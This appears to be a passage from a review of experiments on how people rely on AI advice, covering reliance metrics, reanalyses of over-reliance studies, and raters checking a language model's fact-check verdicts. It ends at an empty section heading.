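The **rational baseline** is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the model or always following the person. Here it is 85, the model's score.

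The **rational benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information as well as possible to choose between the two answers in each case. With perfect information, she would choose correctly in all 38 disagreements and score 55 + 30 + 8 = 93. She would follow the model in 30 of the 38, so the appropriate reliance level is 79%. Combining the two answers can add at most eight points to the baseline. Guo and colleagues use this gap between baseline and benchmark as their unit of loss.

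The **mis-reliant benchmark** is the best possible score for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the evaluator does. Without the display, the reviewer follows it 20 times. An ideal decision-maker would follow it in 20 cases where the model is right and keep the reviewer's own answer in the other 18, eight of which are right, for a score of 55 + 20 + 8 = 83. With the display, the reviewer follows the model 31 times, one more than the number of useful switches. The ideal decision-maker would therefore have to give up one of the eight right answers, so the best possible score is 55 + 30 + 7 = 92.

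The **reliance loss** is the rational benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, and the **discrimination loss** is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the evaluator's actual score. Both are divided by the eight-point gap.

| | No display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 93 | 93 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 83 | 92 |
| Actual score | 79 | 84 |
| Reliance loss | 10/8 = 1.25 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
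| Discrimination loss | 4/8 = 0.5 | 8/8 = 1.0 |

The display removes nine tenths of the reviewer's reliance loss but doubles her discrimination loss. She now follows the model about as often as she should, but she is worse at choosing when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues measure the loss by payoff rather than by distance from the ideal reliance level, because that distance can be meaningless. If the person and the model were both guessing, every reliance level would give the same payoff.

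Discrimination loss needs the same caution as RSR. An evaluator who accepts everything has a discrimination loss of zero, because at 100% reliance there are no cases left to choose between. Her total loss is then a reliance loss of 1, which is less than the 1.125 that the reviewer loses with the display. The possible discrimination loss also varies with the reliance level. Someone who chose at random which disagreements to follow would have an expected discrimination loss of 1.05 at the reviewer's first reliance level and 1.38 at her second. Following the model more often therefore explains only part of the doubling in the reviewer's discrimination loss, which also rose from about half the random figure to almost three quarters of it.

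### What the framework found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, from 2021, Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer questions from the American law school admission test with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. Some also saw explanations of the model's most confident answer or its two most confident answers. People with the model did better than either alone, but explanations produced no measurable further improvement. The explanations improved decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

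The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the model more often than was ideal in every condition, but this caused very little of their loss, almost all of which was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. According to Guo and colleagues, people needed help recognising the questions on which the model was likely to fail. A designer who read only the original diagnosis might instead try to make people more sceptical of the model in general.

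The reanalysis of a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, exposed a flaw in the study's design. Lai and Tan had reported that people accepted more predictions and performed better as the display showed more information from the model. Even random highlights, used as a placebo, ranked above the prediction alone on both acceptance and performance. Guo and colleagues found that always following the model would have beaten people's actual performance in every condition, and that the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than always following the model. The experiment could therefore show people becoming more willing to follow a model that outperformed them, but it left them almost no room to improve on the model's predictions.

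Telling people the model's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them highlights, but a smaller discrimination loss.

### Recent studies of when people switch

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, show that a switching rate can mislead because it can stay steady while people get worse at choosing when to switch. They gave 249 people two batches of six logic questions, with advice that was right on four questions in each batch. Between the batches, some participants took a tutorial that revealed their mistakes. Among those who took it and had underestimated their score on the first batch, the switching rate was 47% before the tutorial and 48% after, but RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.45, RSR from 0.72 to 0.30, and accuracy from 73% to 55%.

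The tutorial may not be the only reason that results fell among people who had underestimated their score. People who underestimate their score on a batch of six tasks often had a lucky batch, so their results would tend to fall on the next one anyway. He et al. also highlighted the parts of the text that most influenced the model, and found no clear benefit from the highlighting.

Conversely, reliance can change while accuracy stays the same. A pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), added predicted outcomes to a model's recommendations. People over-relied on the recommendations more and tended to be worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, but their performance was similar across conditions.

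Experts can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments with teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players. Each team gave an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They kept 98.0% of their right first answers and adopted a correct AI answer in 94.4% of the cases where they should have.

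The headline over-reliance rate of 1.7% understates the risk of being misled by the AI teammates, because it is calculated over all correct first answers, including those where the teammates were also correct and could not have misled anyone. When both teammates agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%. RSR avoids this by counting only cases in which the model is wrong.

Agreement between the AI teammates seems to have mattered far more than their explanations. Teams switched 82% of the time when both gave the same correct answer and 45% when they disagreed. An observer who coded recordings of the discussions attributed 54.8% of revisions to the AI teammates' agreement and 4.4% to their explanations.

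Switching also depends on what happened in earlier cases. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose a series of patients, first alone and then with a simulated assistant, and asked after each case how much they trusted it. In cases where they initially disagreed with the assistant, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Showing reasons against the assistant's advice when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, reduced these errors by up to 38%.

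Those figures are similar to RAIR and RSR but not identical. The diagnosis task had four options, so a doctor who disagreed with a wrong recommendation might also have been wrong. A doctor who then accepted the recommendation replaced one mistake with another. RSR excludes such cases because it counts only those in which the first answer was right.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. For example, if a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, is advised that 50% are, and settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, the average weight was 0.51. Like the switching rate, this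 figure doesn't show whether people were right to move.

### Mistakes that the evaluator and the model share

In the tax example the model makes 15 mistakes, and the reviewer makes seven of them too. RAIR, RSR and the switching rate all leave out those seven. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases on purpose. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, an experimenter cannot tell whether the person relied on herself or on the model. If her first answer and the advice were both wrong but her final answer is right, they regard this as collaboration rather than reliance.

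That is reasonable for a study of advice-taking but a serious gap for a study of interpretability tools. Suppose that in four of the seven cases, an obvious slip in the written reasoning made the reviewer see that she and the model were both wrong. Her accuracy with the display would be 88% instead of 84%, and her error detection rate would be 47% instead of 20%, but RAIR, RSR and switching would not change. The method of Guo and colleagues has the same gap because its ideal decision-maker can only choose between the two answers on offer.

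People seem to catch few of the mistakes they share with an AI system. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Participants changed an answer that the system agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. They also spent about half as long on their final decision when the system agreed with them.

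Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation as an attention check, and 87% of the participants shown it missed the instruction. In all of these cases, the system had agreed with the participant's first answer. People may read explanations mainly to settle a disagreement. If so, they will often skip an explanation when the system agrees with them, even if it would expose a mistake they share with the system.

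The quiz teams did better, reaching the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor their AI teammates had it at first. But they were experts who discussed each question, and when one AI teammate repeated their wrong answer, they still failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time.

An experimenter can close the gap by reporting the error detection rate over all wrong outputs alongside RSR.

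### Too few cases

The reviewer's RSR is calculated from only eight of the 100 cases, and it fell from 0.75 to 0.38 because three of them changed. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.41 to 0.93 without the display and 0.14 to 0.69 with it, so chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall this large, an experimenter would need about 27 such cases in each condition, which would take about 330 questions per condition. Detecting a fall from 0.75 to 0.65 would take about 4,100 questions per condition. Both figures assume independent cases, and real studies need more because each participant answers several questions.

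The shortage gets worse as models improve, because an evaluator is less often right when the model is wrong. It was already severe in the logic experiment of He and colleagues, where each batch contained only two misleading pieces of advice. A participant could show self-reliance at most twice, and only when her own first answer was right. Individual scores for RSR had a standard deviation of about 0.44, close to the maximum for a score between 0 and 1, so most people scored at or near 0 or 1.

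Schemmer and colleagues got more usable cases by making the model wrong half the time. People may respond differently to a model that fails so often, but the participants received no feedback during the main task, which made the high error rate harder to notice.

### How a first answer can change the final one

Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. The evaluator may cling to her first answer, an effect known as anchoring. She will also have thought about the case before seeing the advice, which may make her better at judging the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that anchoring could explain the low RAIR in their experiment, and they describe their measures as an approximation of real behaviour.

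Researchers also use the two-stage procedure to reduce over-reliance. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists it among four "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice. The other three show the advice only on request, delay it by 30 seconds, or give the explanation without the recommendation. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. A two-stage study of an interpretability tool therefore tests the tool together with a procedure that can itself reduce deference.

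Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis used a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the model's predictions from the start, while the other made their own predictions before seeing the model's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning the amount they relied on the model was closer to the ideal. But these people also had a slightly higher discrimination loss, meaning they were slightly worse at choosing which cases to rely on it for.

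The comparison between the reviewer's two batches is still fair, because she answers first in both. But the result may not apply in an office where nobody asks for her answer first.

A second group that sees the model's answer immediately would show how much answering first affects the results. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead predicting each person's first answer from a dataset of cases that people solved without advice. This leaves the task unchanged but replaces an observed answer with an estimated one.

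### What the ideal decision-maker could have known

The benchmark of 93 in the tax example assumes that an ideal decision-maker could tell who was right in every disagreement. Real cases seldom contain enough information for that. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which nobody can identify in advance. A perfect-information benchmark counts every missed random error against the evaluator, as if it had been avoidable.

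Estimating a benchmark from data can produce the same problem. When each case is a unique text, the dataset contains only one outcome for it, so a benchmark calculated directly from the data assumes that the ideal decision-maker knew that outcome. This is a form of overfitting, and Guo and colleagues use the result only as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases into clusters, assume the decision-maker knows only which cluster a case belongs to, and check the result on data not used for the clustering.

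The choice can greatly change the size of the losses. Suppose the 38 disagreements consist of 28 routine questions, of which the model gets 26 right, and ten questions about a new tax rule, of which it gets four right. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the best policy is to follow the model on routine questions and the reviewer on the new rule. The benchmark is then 55 + 26 + 6 = 87, not 93.

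The reviewer's discrimination loss falls from 8 points to 2.4 with the display, and from 4 points to 1.1 without it. Most of what looked like poor judgement was a failure to foresee things she could not have foreseen. The loss is still roughly twice as large with the display, so the comparison between the two conditions holds, although the original figures were too high.

Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results, including the finding that discrimination loss dominated in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The upper bound tends to inflate discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with clustered cases.

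## Experiments that show people how a predictive model works

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, accuracy rose while people caught fewer errors, which shows the pattern from the tax example in real data. The model was right about 12 of the 16 asking prices that each participant judged. Three car experts had decided the correct answers without seeing the model's advice. All the participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a professional dealer. Participants did not learn during the task whether an answer was right.

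The experiment had four groups of 60 people. The first group saw only the model's overall verdict. The second also saw the partial verdicts from the photographs and the technical specifications. The third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation of one or two sentences. The fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its own explanation. The explanation for the photograph verdict could mention scratches but not mileage, and the one for the specification verdict could do the reverse.

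| Display | Correct acceptance rate | Error detection rate | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Partial verdicts added | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Partial verdicts and explanations added | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 75% | | |

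Mishra and colleagues did not report the last two columns, which come from applying the signal detection formulas to their published rates. Between the barest display and the fullest, accuracy rose by five points, but sensitivity rose only from 0.31 to 0.38. If every decision is treated as independent, the gain in sensitivity is about half its standard error, while the shift in the threshold is almost four times its standard error. People became more willing to accept the model's predictions, but there is no good evidence that they became better at judging them.

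Mishra and colleagues make the same point with a plot that has the correct acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the error detection rate on the vertical axis. A display that improved people's judgement would move a group up and to the right. If a display just made people accept more, error detection would fall by one point for each point that correct acceptance rose, and the group would move along a line with a slope of −1. Lines of constant accuracy have a slope of −3, because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones three to one. Any move to the right that falls less steeply than that raises accuracy.

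With the fullest display, people were 9.6 points further right and 8.4 points lower than with the barest one, a slope of −0.88. That is close to the slope that would result if people simply agreed with the model more often, and it is far too shallow to stop accuracy from rising.

### How certain the fall in error detection is

The fall in error detection is less certain than the rise in acceptance, because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts. The four groups differ significantly in correct acceptance (p = 0.0008) but not in error detection (p = 0.218). For the change in error detection between the barest and fullest displays, a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published rates runs from a fall of 17 points to almost no change.

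Across the pooled groups, people who saw the partial verdicts caught 35.8% of the model's errors, against 41.9% for people who did not (p = 0.040). This was one of several exploratory comparisons, so the result is tentative. Written explanations made much less difference, with people catching 37.7% of errors when they had them and 40.0% when they did not (p = 0.515). The explanations also improved accuracy more reliably than the partial verdicts did. They may therefore not have reduced error detection, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss.

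No group came close to the 75% accuracy its members would have reached by accepting all of the model's verdicts. Participants overrode the model in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. As with the tax reviewer, anything that made them override the model less often stood to raise their accuracy.

Almost all the effect of the partial verdicts came from listings on which the two verdicts agreed. On these listings, showing the verdicts raised correct acceptance from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut error detection from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them barely changed error detection, which was 46.2% without them and 46.7% with them.

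People seem to have taken agreement between the model's partial verdicts as a sign that it was right. But Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, which made agreement useless as evidence. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice. In a deployed system, disagreement may well be a sign that the model is wrong, but this experiment cannot show whether people would learn to use it. The comparison also includes only eight listings of each kind on which the model was wrong.

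### Visible formulas and large mistakes

Researchers had found signs of the same problem several years earlier, with much simpler models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reported four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

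Some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two facts or eight, but the researchers made every version give the same predictions for the apartments they compared, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

The first experiment ended with an unusual apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula priced it far too high because of the bathrooms. A participant who noticed the problem would have named a much lower price.

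| Formula | Average price given, weights visible | Average price given, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts | $1.48 million | $1.36 million |
| Eight facts | $1.38 million | $1.25 million |

People who could see the weights stayed closer to the mistaken prediction. Those who saw the two-fact formula understood it best, as measured by how accurately they could guess its predictions. They were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 or more in the other groups. This understanding did not help them notice when the formula was wrong.

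On ordinary apartments, people's own estimates were off by an average of $232,000 to $248,000, whichever display they saw. People without a model were off by $331,000. An experimenter who tested only ordinary apartments would have concluded that the formula helped and that showing its weights did no harm.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US average, gave much the same results. But in a third, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made its mistakes harder to correct. This suggests that a two-stage design like this one can miss harm that a display does when people see the advice from the start.

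Goldstein and colleagues suspected that the weights overloaded people with detail and distracted them from the apartment. They tested this in a fourth experiment, in which half the participants saw a message that flagged strange apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people gave the three-bathroom apartment an average price of $1.43 million if they could see the weights and $1.32 million if they could not. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the two groups who saw the message differed by about $50,000, which could be due to chance.

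The warning also helped people who could not see the weights. They needed a reason to look harder at the apartment, and information about the formula did not give them one. Overload is still a conjecture, because the researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about. The finding on large mistakes comes from three unusual apartments, two of which the researchers invented.

### Explanations of image classifiers

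Several studies from around 2020 tested saliency maps, which are feature highlights for images. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people to guess a person's age from a photograph. Most saw a model's prediction before guessing, and some also saw one of three maps.

The genuine map came from the model that made the prediction, and tended to highlight the eyes and the lines on the face. The misleading map came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on altered photographs so that it would use the background to predict age. The random map was a placebo tool, made up of coloured blotches near the edge of the picture and not based on any model.

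| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and genuine map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and misleading map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

The prediction helped, but the differences between the last four rows were small enough to be due to chance. Calling the model "Pat" and giving it a picture also brought the error down to 8.0 years. The faulty maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, even on photographs where its prediction was poor. People rated how clear and reasonable the maps seemed, giving the genuine ones 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7.

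The experiment shows that the maps had little influence on people's decisions. All the predictions came from the same sound model, so people lost no accuracy by ignoring an absurd map and following the prediction. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would notice that a model was judging age by the background, or would follow it anyway.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether saliency maps help people understand a classifier's mistake once they know about it. They showed online workers an image with its correct label, told them that the classifier had mislabelled it, and asked which of five wrong labels it had chosen. In the first experiment, workers without maps were right 81% of the time and workers with maps 73%. The two groups had judged different images, so the researchers ran a second experiment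 in which separate groups judged the same 200 images. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

The maps lowered accuracy mostly on images where the classifier had confused two things that look alike. In the second experiment, accuracy on those images fell from 84% to 66%. One possible reason is that the maps distracted workers from a simple method. The other four options were drawn at random from about a thousand labels, so a worker could often find the answer by choosing the option that looked most like the object. Because the workers knew that every output was wrong, the study provides some evidence about how well people understand errors, but it did not measure an error detection rate.

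*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for comparing different kinds of visual explanation. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They used photographs of birds for the main comparison because most people cannot tell similar species apart, and hid the species names so that participants had only the explanations to go on.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first task and 25% in the second.

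| Method | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the correct species, model right | Picked the correct species, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

GradCAM produces a saliency map for an ordinary classifier. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and can show how much each patch contributed. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with parts of training images, and ProtoTree arranges the comparisons as a series of yes-or-no steps.

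Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust predictions. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because with the names hidden they would have had nothing to judge. The study shows that people could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones from these explanations, but it doesn't show how readily they would have believed the predictions without them.

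In the distinction task, GradCAM was easily the best of the four methods when the model was right. When the model was wrong, which is when an evaluator needs help, participants using GradCAM performed at about chance level.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

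These studies relied on online workers with little training, but later work gives some reason to doubt that experts would do better. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI system, and explanations in words led them to over-rely on it. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested 119 people who work with machine learning. When they had interpretability tools, they were 17% less accurate about a model and its data and spent far less time on the task.

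### Prior beliefs and the look of the display

An evaluator may accept an output because the display matches what she already thought. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* gives an example from job counselling.

In that 2022 paper, counsellors were more confident in their assessments when the explanation overlapped with their own beliefs, and less confident when it did not. If confidence depends on this overlap, an experimenter who sees acceptance rise cannot easily tell whether the explanation informed people or just matched what they already believed.

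Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, tried to separate these effects. They compared the decisions people made with a model whose workings were visible and with one whose workings were hidden, controlling for people's prior beliefs. They counted reliance as excessive only if it went beyond what was reasonable given the available information, a standard similar to the rational benchmark of Guo and colleagues. People could still over-rely on a model when its workings were visible, and the amount of over-reliance varied between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable.

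Changing only how a model is presented can change how people use it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model in two logically equivalent forms. One was a score that adds or subtracts points for each fact about a case, and the other was a list of rules, such as "yes if A and B are true, or if C is true". People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with decimals, which made the score look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

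The model had not changed, so a designer cannot use the information in a tool to predict how the tool will affect error detection. A tool that passes a test may fail it after someone tidies its display.

Extra numbers can also persuade people without helping them check a model's recommendations. In the pilot study *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 121 participants decided whether to approve 12 loans. Showing forecasts of how much money each choice would make or lose increased over-reliance. The same model produced the forecasts and the recommendations, so a bad recommendation came with a forecast that supported it.

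### An experiment in which explanations helped

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people over-rely on a model when checking it isn't worth the effort. An evaluator can engage with the task, by solving it herself or checking the model's answer, or she can save effort by simply accepting the answer. She weighs the effort of engaging against the reward for being right.

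On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier. It will do little on an easy task, because the evaluator can solve the task herself with little effort. It will also do little if checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments had this second problem. For instance, to check an explanation of an answer about a long passage, a person has to read the passage, and by then she could answer the question herself.

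Five studies with 731 people tested the account. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people shown the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. A later study with 114 new participants found the same reduction on large mazes.

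Another group received the route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right, up"). The directions contained the same information as the highlighting but were tedious to follow through a maze. This group over-relied as much as people who saw only the suggested exit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the errors as obvious as they could, by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people do not follow a model when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

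People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit payment for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

The comparison between highlighting and written directions is the best evidence for the account, because only the effort of checking differed. The result on medium mazes counts against the account. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would reduce over-reliance there too, and when it didn't, they suggested that the mazes were not hard enough. They may be right, but the account is difficult to refute because it doesn't specify in advance how hard a task must be.

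### How far ease of checking reconciles the results

Mazes differ from most tasks because a highlighted route amounts to a proof. An evaluator who knows nothing about the AI system can see that the answer is right if the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and that the suggestion has failed if it crosses one.

None of the other displays offered such a test. A buyer may agree with a sentence about a car's mileage and still not know whether the price is fair. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, but a classifier can rely on the right part of a bird and still misidentify the species. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, citing Fok and Weld's argument that transparency is most useful when it lets people confirm or reject an answer.

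So a display can be expected to raise error detection only if it contains something that differs between right and wrong outputs and the evaluator can find it without much effort. The written directions in the maze study contained such a difference, but finding it took too much effort. The explanations of car prices were easy to read but contained nothing that differed between right and wrong outputs. Displays that give raters evidence for or against a language model's answer are an attempt to meet both conditions.

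The apartment formula also fits this explanation. Anyone who could see the weights could have worked out that three bathrooms added more than a million dollars to the price of a tiny apartment, but few people seem to have used this information until they saw a message prompting them to look.

Ease of checking is a weaker explanation for why a display would do harm. If an explanation is useless or takes too much work, people should ignore it and catch as many errors as before. This happened with the written directions. But people caught fewer errors when they saw the partial verdicts on cars, and they corrected the apartment formula less when they saw its weights. The most likely explanations are that verdicts that agreed gave people false reassurance and that the weights distracted them, but neither experiment proves this.

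A designer therefore needs to know how a display affects people when it gives them no way to check the answer. The maze study is little help here because its explanations were perfect by design, so every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are rarely so complete. A model may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and an evaluator who has learned that the reasons are easy to check may then accept the answer with more confidence than before. Participants were also solving low-stakes puzzles, which some of them enjoyed, so they may have tried harder than a reviewer would at the end of a working day.

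Laboratory conditions could also make people less careful. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that participants usually face a long run of similar decisions, which may make them complacent. Someone who consults a model once a week might check it more carefully. This matters most for absolute rates, such as the 35.4% of errors that people caught with the fullest display of car prices. It matters less for comparisons between displays because every group goes through the same run of decisions, though a display could still do more harm to people who are already bored.

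A better test of the ease-of-checking account would keep the task and the amount of reading the same and vary only whether the display contains a clue to the model's errors. If the account is right, people should catch more errors when the clue is present. A third group with no display would show whether people catch fewer errors with a display that lacks the clue than with no display.

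## Experiments with people who check language-model answers

An experiment at Google DeepMind comes close to such a test. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The workers saw different parts of an AI assistant's output, except for one group that had no assistance. Three trained raters had already labelled each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority label counted as the truth.

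The assistant was a language model trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

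The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and unaided raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. A developer could therefore accept the assistant's confident verdicts and send these 280 sentences to human raters. Jain and colleagues wanted to know what to show those raters.

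### Evidence with and without a verdict

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different selections from the assistant's output. The table gives the share of sentences that raters in three of the groups judged correctly.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
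| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure is calculated from the group's overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues give the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another, and only the lower figure fits their separate scores. Since a sentence is either accurate or not, a rater who judges it correctly when the assistant is wrong has in effect rejected the assistant's verdict. The first two columns of figures therefore correspond to the correct acceptance rate and the error detection rate, although some groups never saw the verdict.

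Only the display of search results with evidence significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). It helped on sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the rest.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts produced the pattern from the tax example. Compared with unaided raters, people who saw this display did 15 points better where the assistant was right and about 16 points worse where it was wrong. The assistant was right more often than wrong, so average accuracy still rose by 2.5 points. That rise could be due to chance, but the fall in error detection almost certainly was not (p < 0.001). Sensitivity, calculated with the signal detection formulas, was 0.85 without assistance, about 0.95 with the reasoning and verdicts, and 1.18 with evidence alone. Adding the reasoning and verdicts mostly made people readier to agree with the assistant, with a threshold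 of −0.60 compared with −0.13 for unaided raters.

Among the other displays, a verdict with a confidence score significantly reduced error detection (p = 0.042), but a verdict on its own and reasoning without a verdict did not. Search results without the selected quotes made no clear difference to either rate. Neither did a "debate" display, which made a full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored it.

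Raters who saw only evidence had no verdict to defer to, which may be the main reason they did not repeat the assistant's mistakes. The evidence may also have been sound in some cases where the verdict was wrong, for instance if the assistant found the right web page but misread it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that sorting sentences by the final verdict hides such cases.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from the fuller display. Only the harm has a p-value below about 0.006, the threshold set by a standard correction for the nine comparisons with the unaided group.

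The display with reasoning and verdicts still reduced error detection in a further set of groups, where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters offered this bonus did somewhat better on the sentences that the assistant had misjudged than those without it (67.1% versus 61.4%). A larger reward did help in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because a route takes seconds to check while a fact may take several searches.

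### What changed when raters had practice

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience checking facts. Without assistance, the workers judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the earlier wave. Search results with evidence no longer clearly affected accuracy. The fullest display, which included the reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004), though it had not significantly lowered it in the earlier wave.

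A likely explanation is that practised raters already got more of these sentences right on their own, so the assistant's correct verdicts could improve their accuracy less and its wrong ones could reduce it more. The assistant was still right only 60.5% of the time, well below the raters, so anything that led them to follow it more often was likely to lower their accuracy.

Experience was not randomly assigned, so the difference between the waves may partly reflect which workers came back. The comparison between displays within the later wave does not have this problem. A display that is harmless when a team tests it on newcomers could therefore become harmful over a year of deployment, even if the tool does not change.

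Sending only the difficult sentences to people did improve accuracy. Between the two waves, the researchers gave the evidence display to a larger group and took a majority vote for each sentence. Combining these votes with the assistant's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy over the full set, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The 91.3% figure may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

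### Explanations compared with sources

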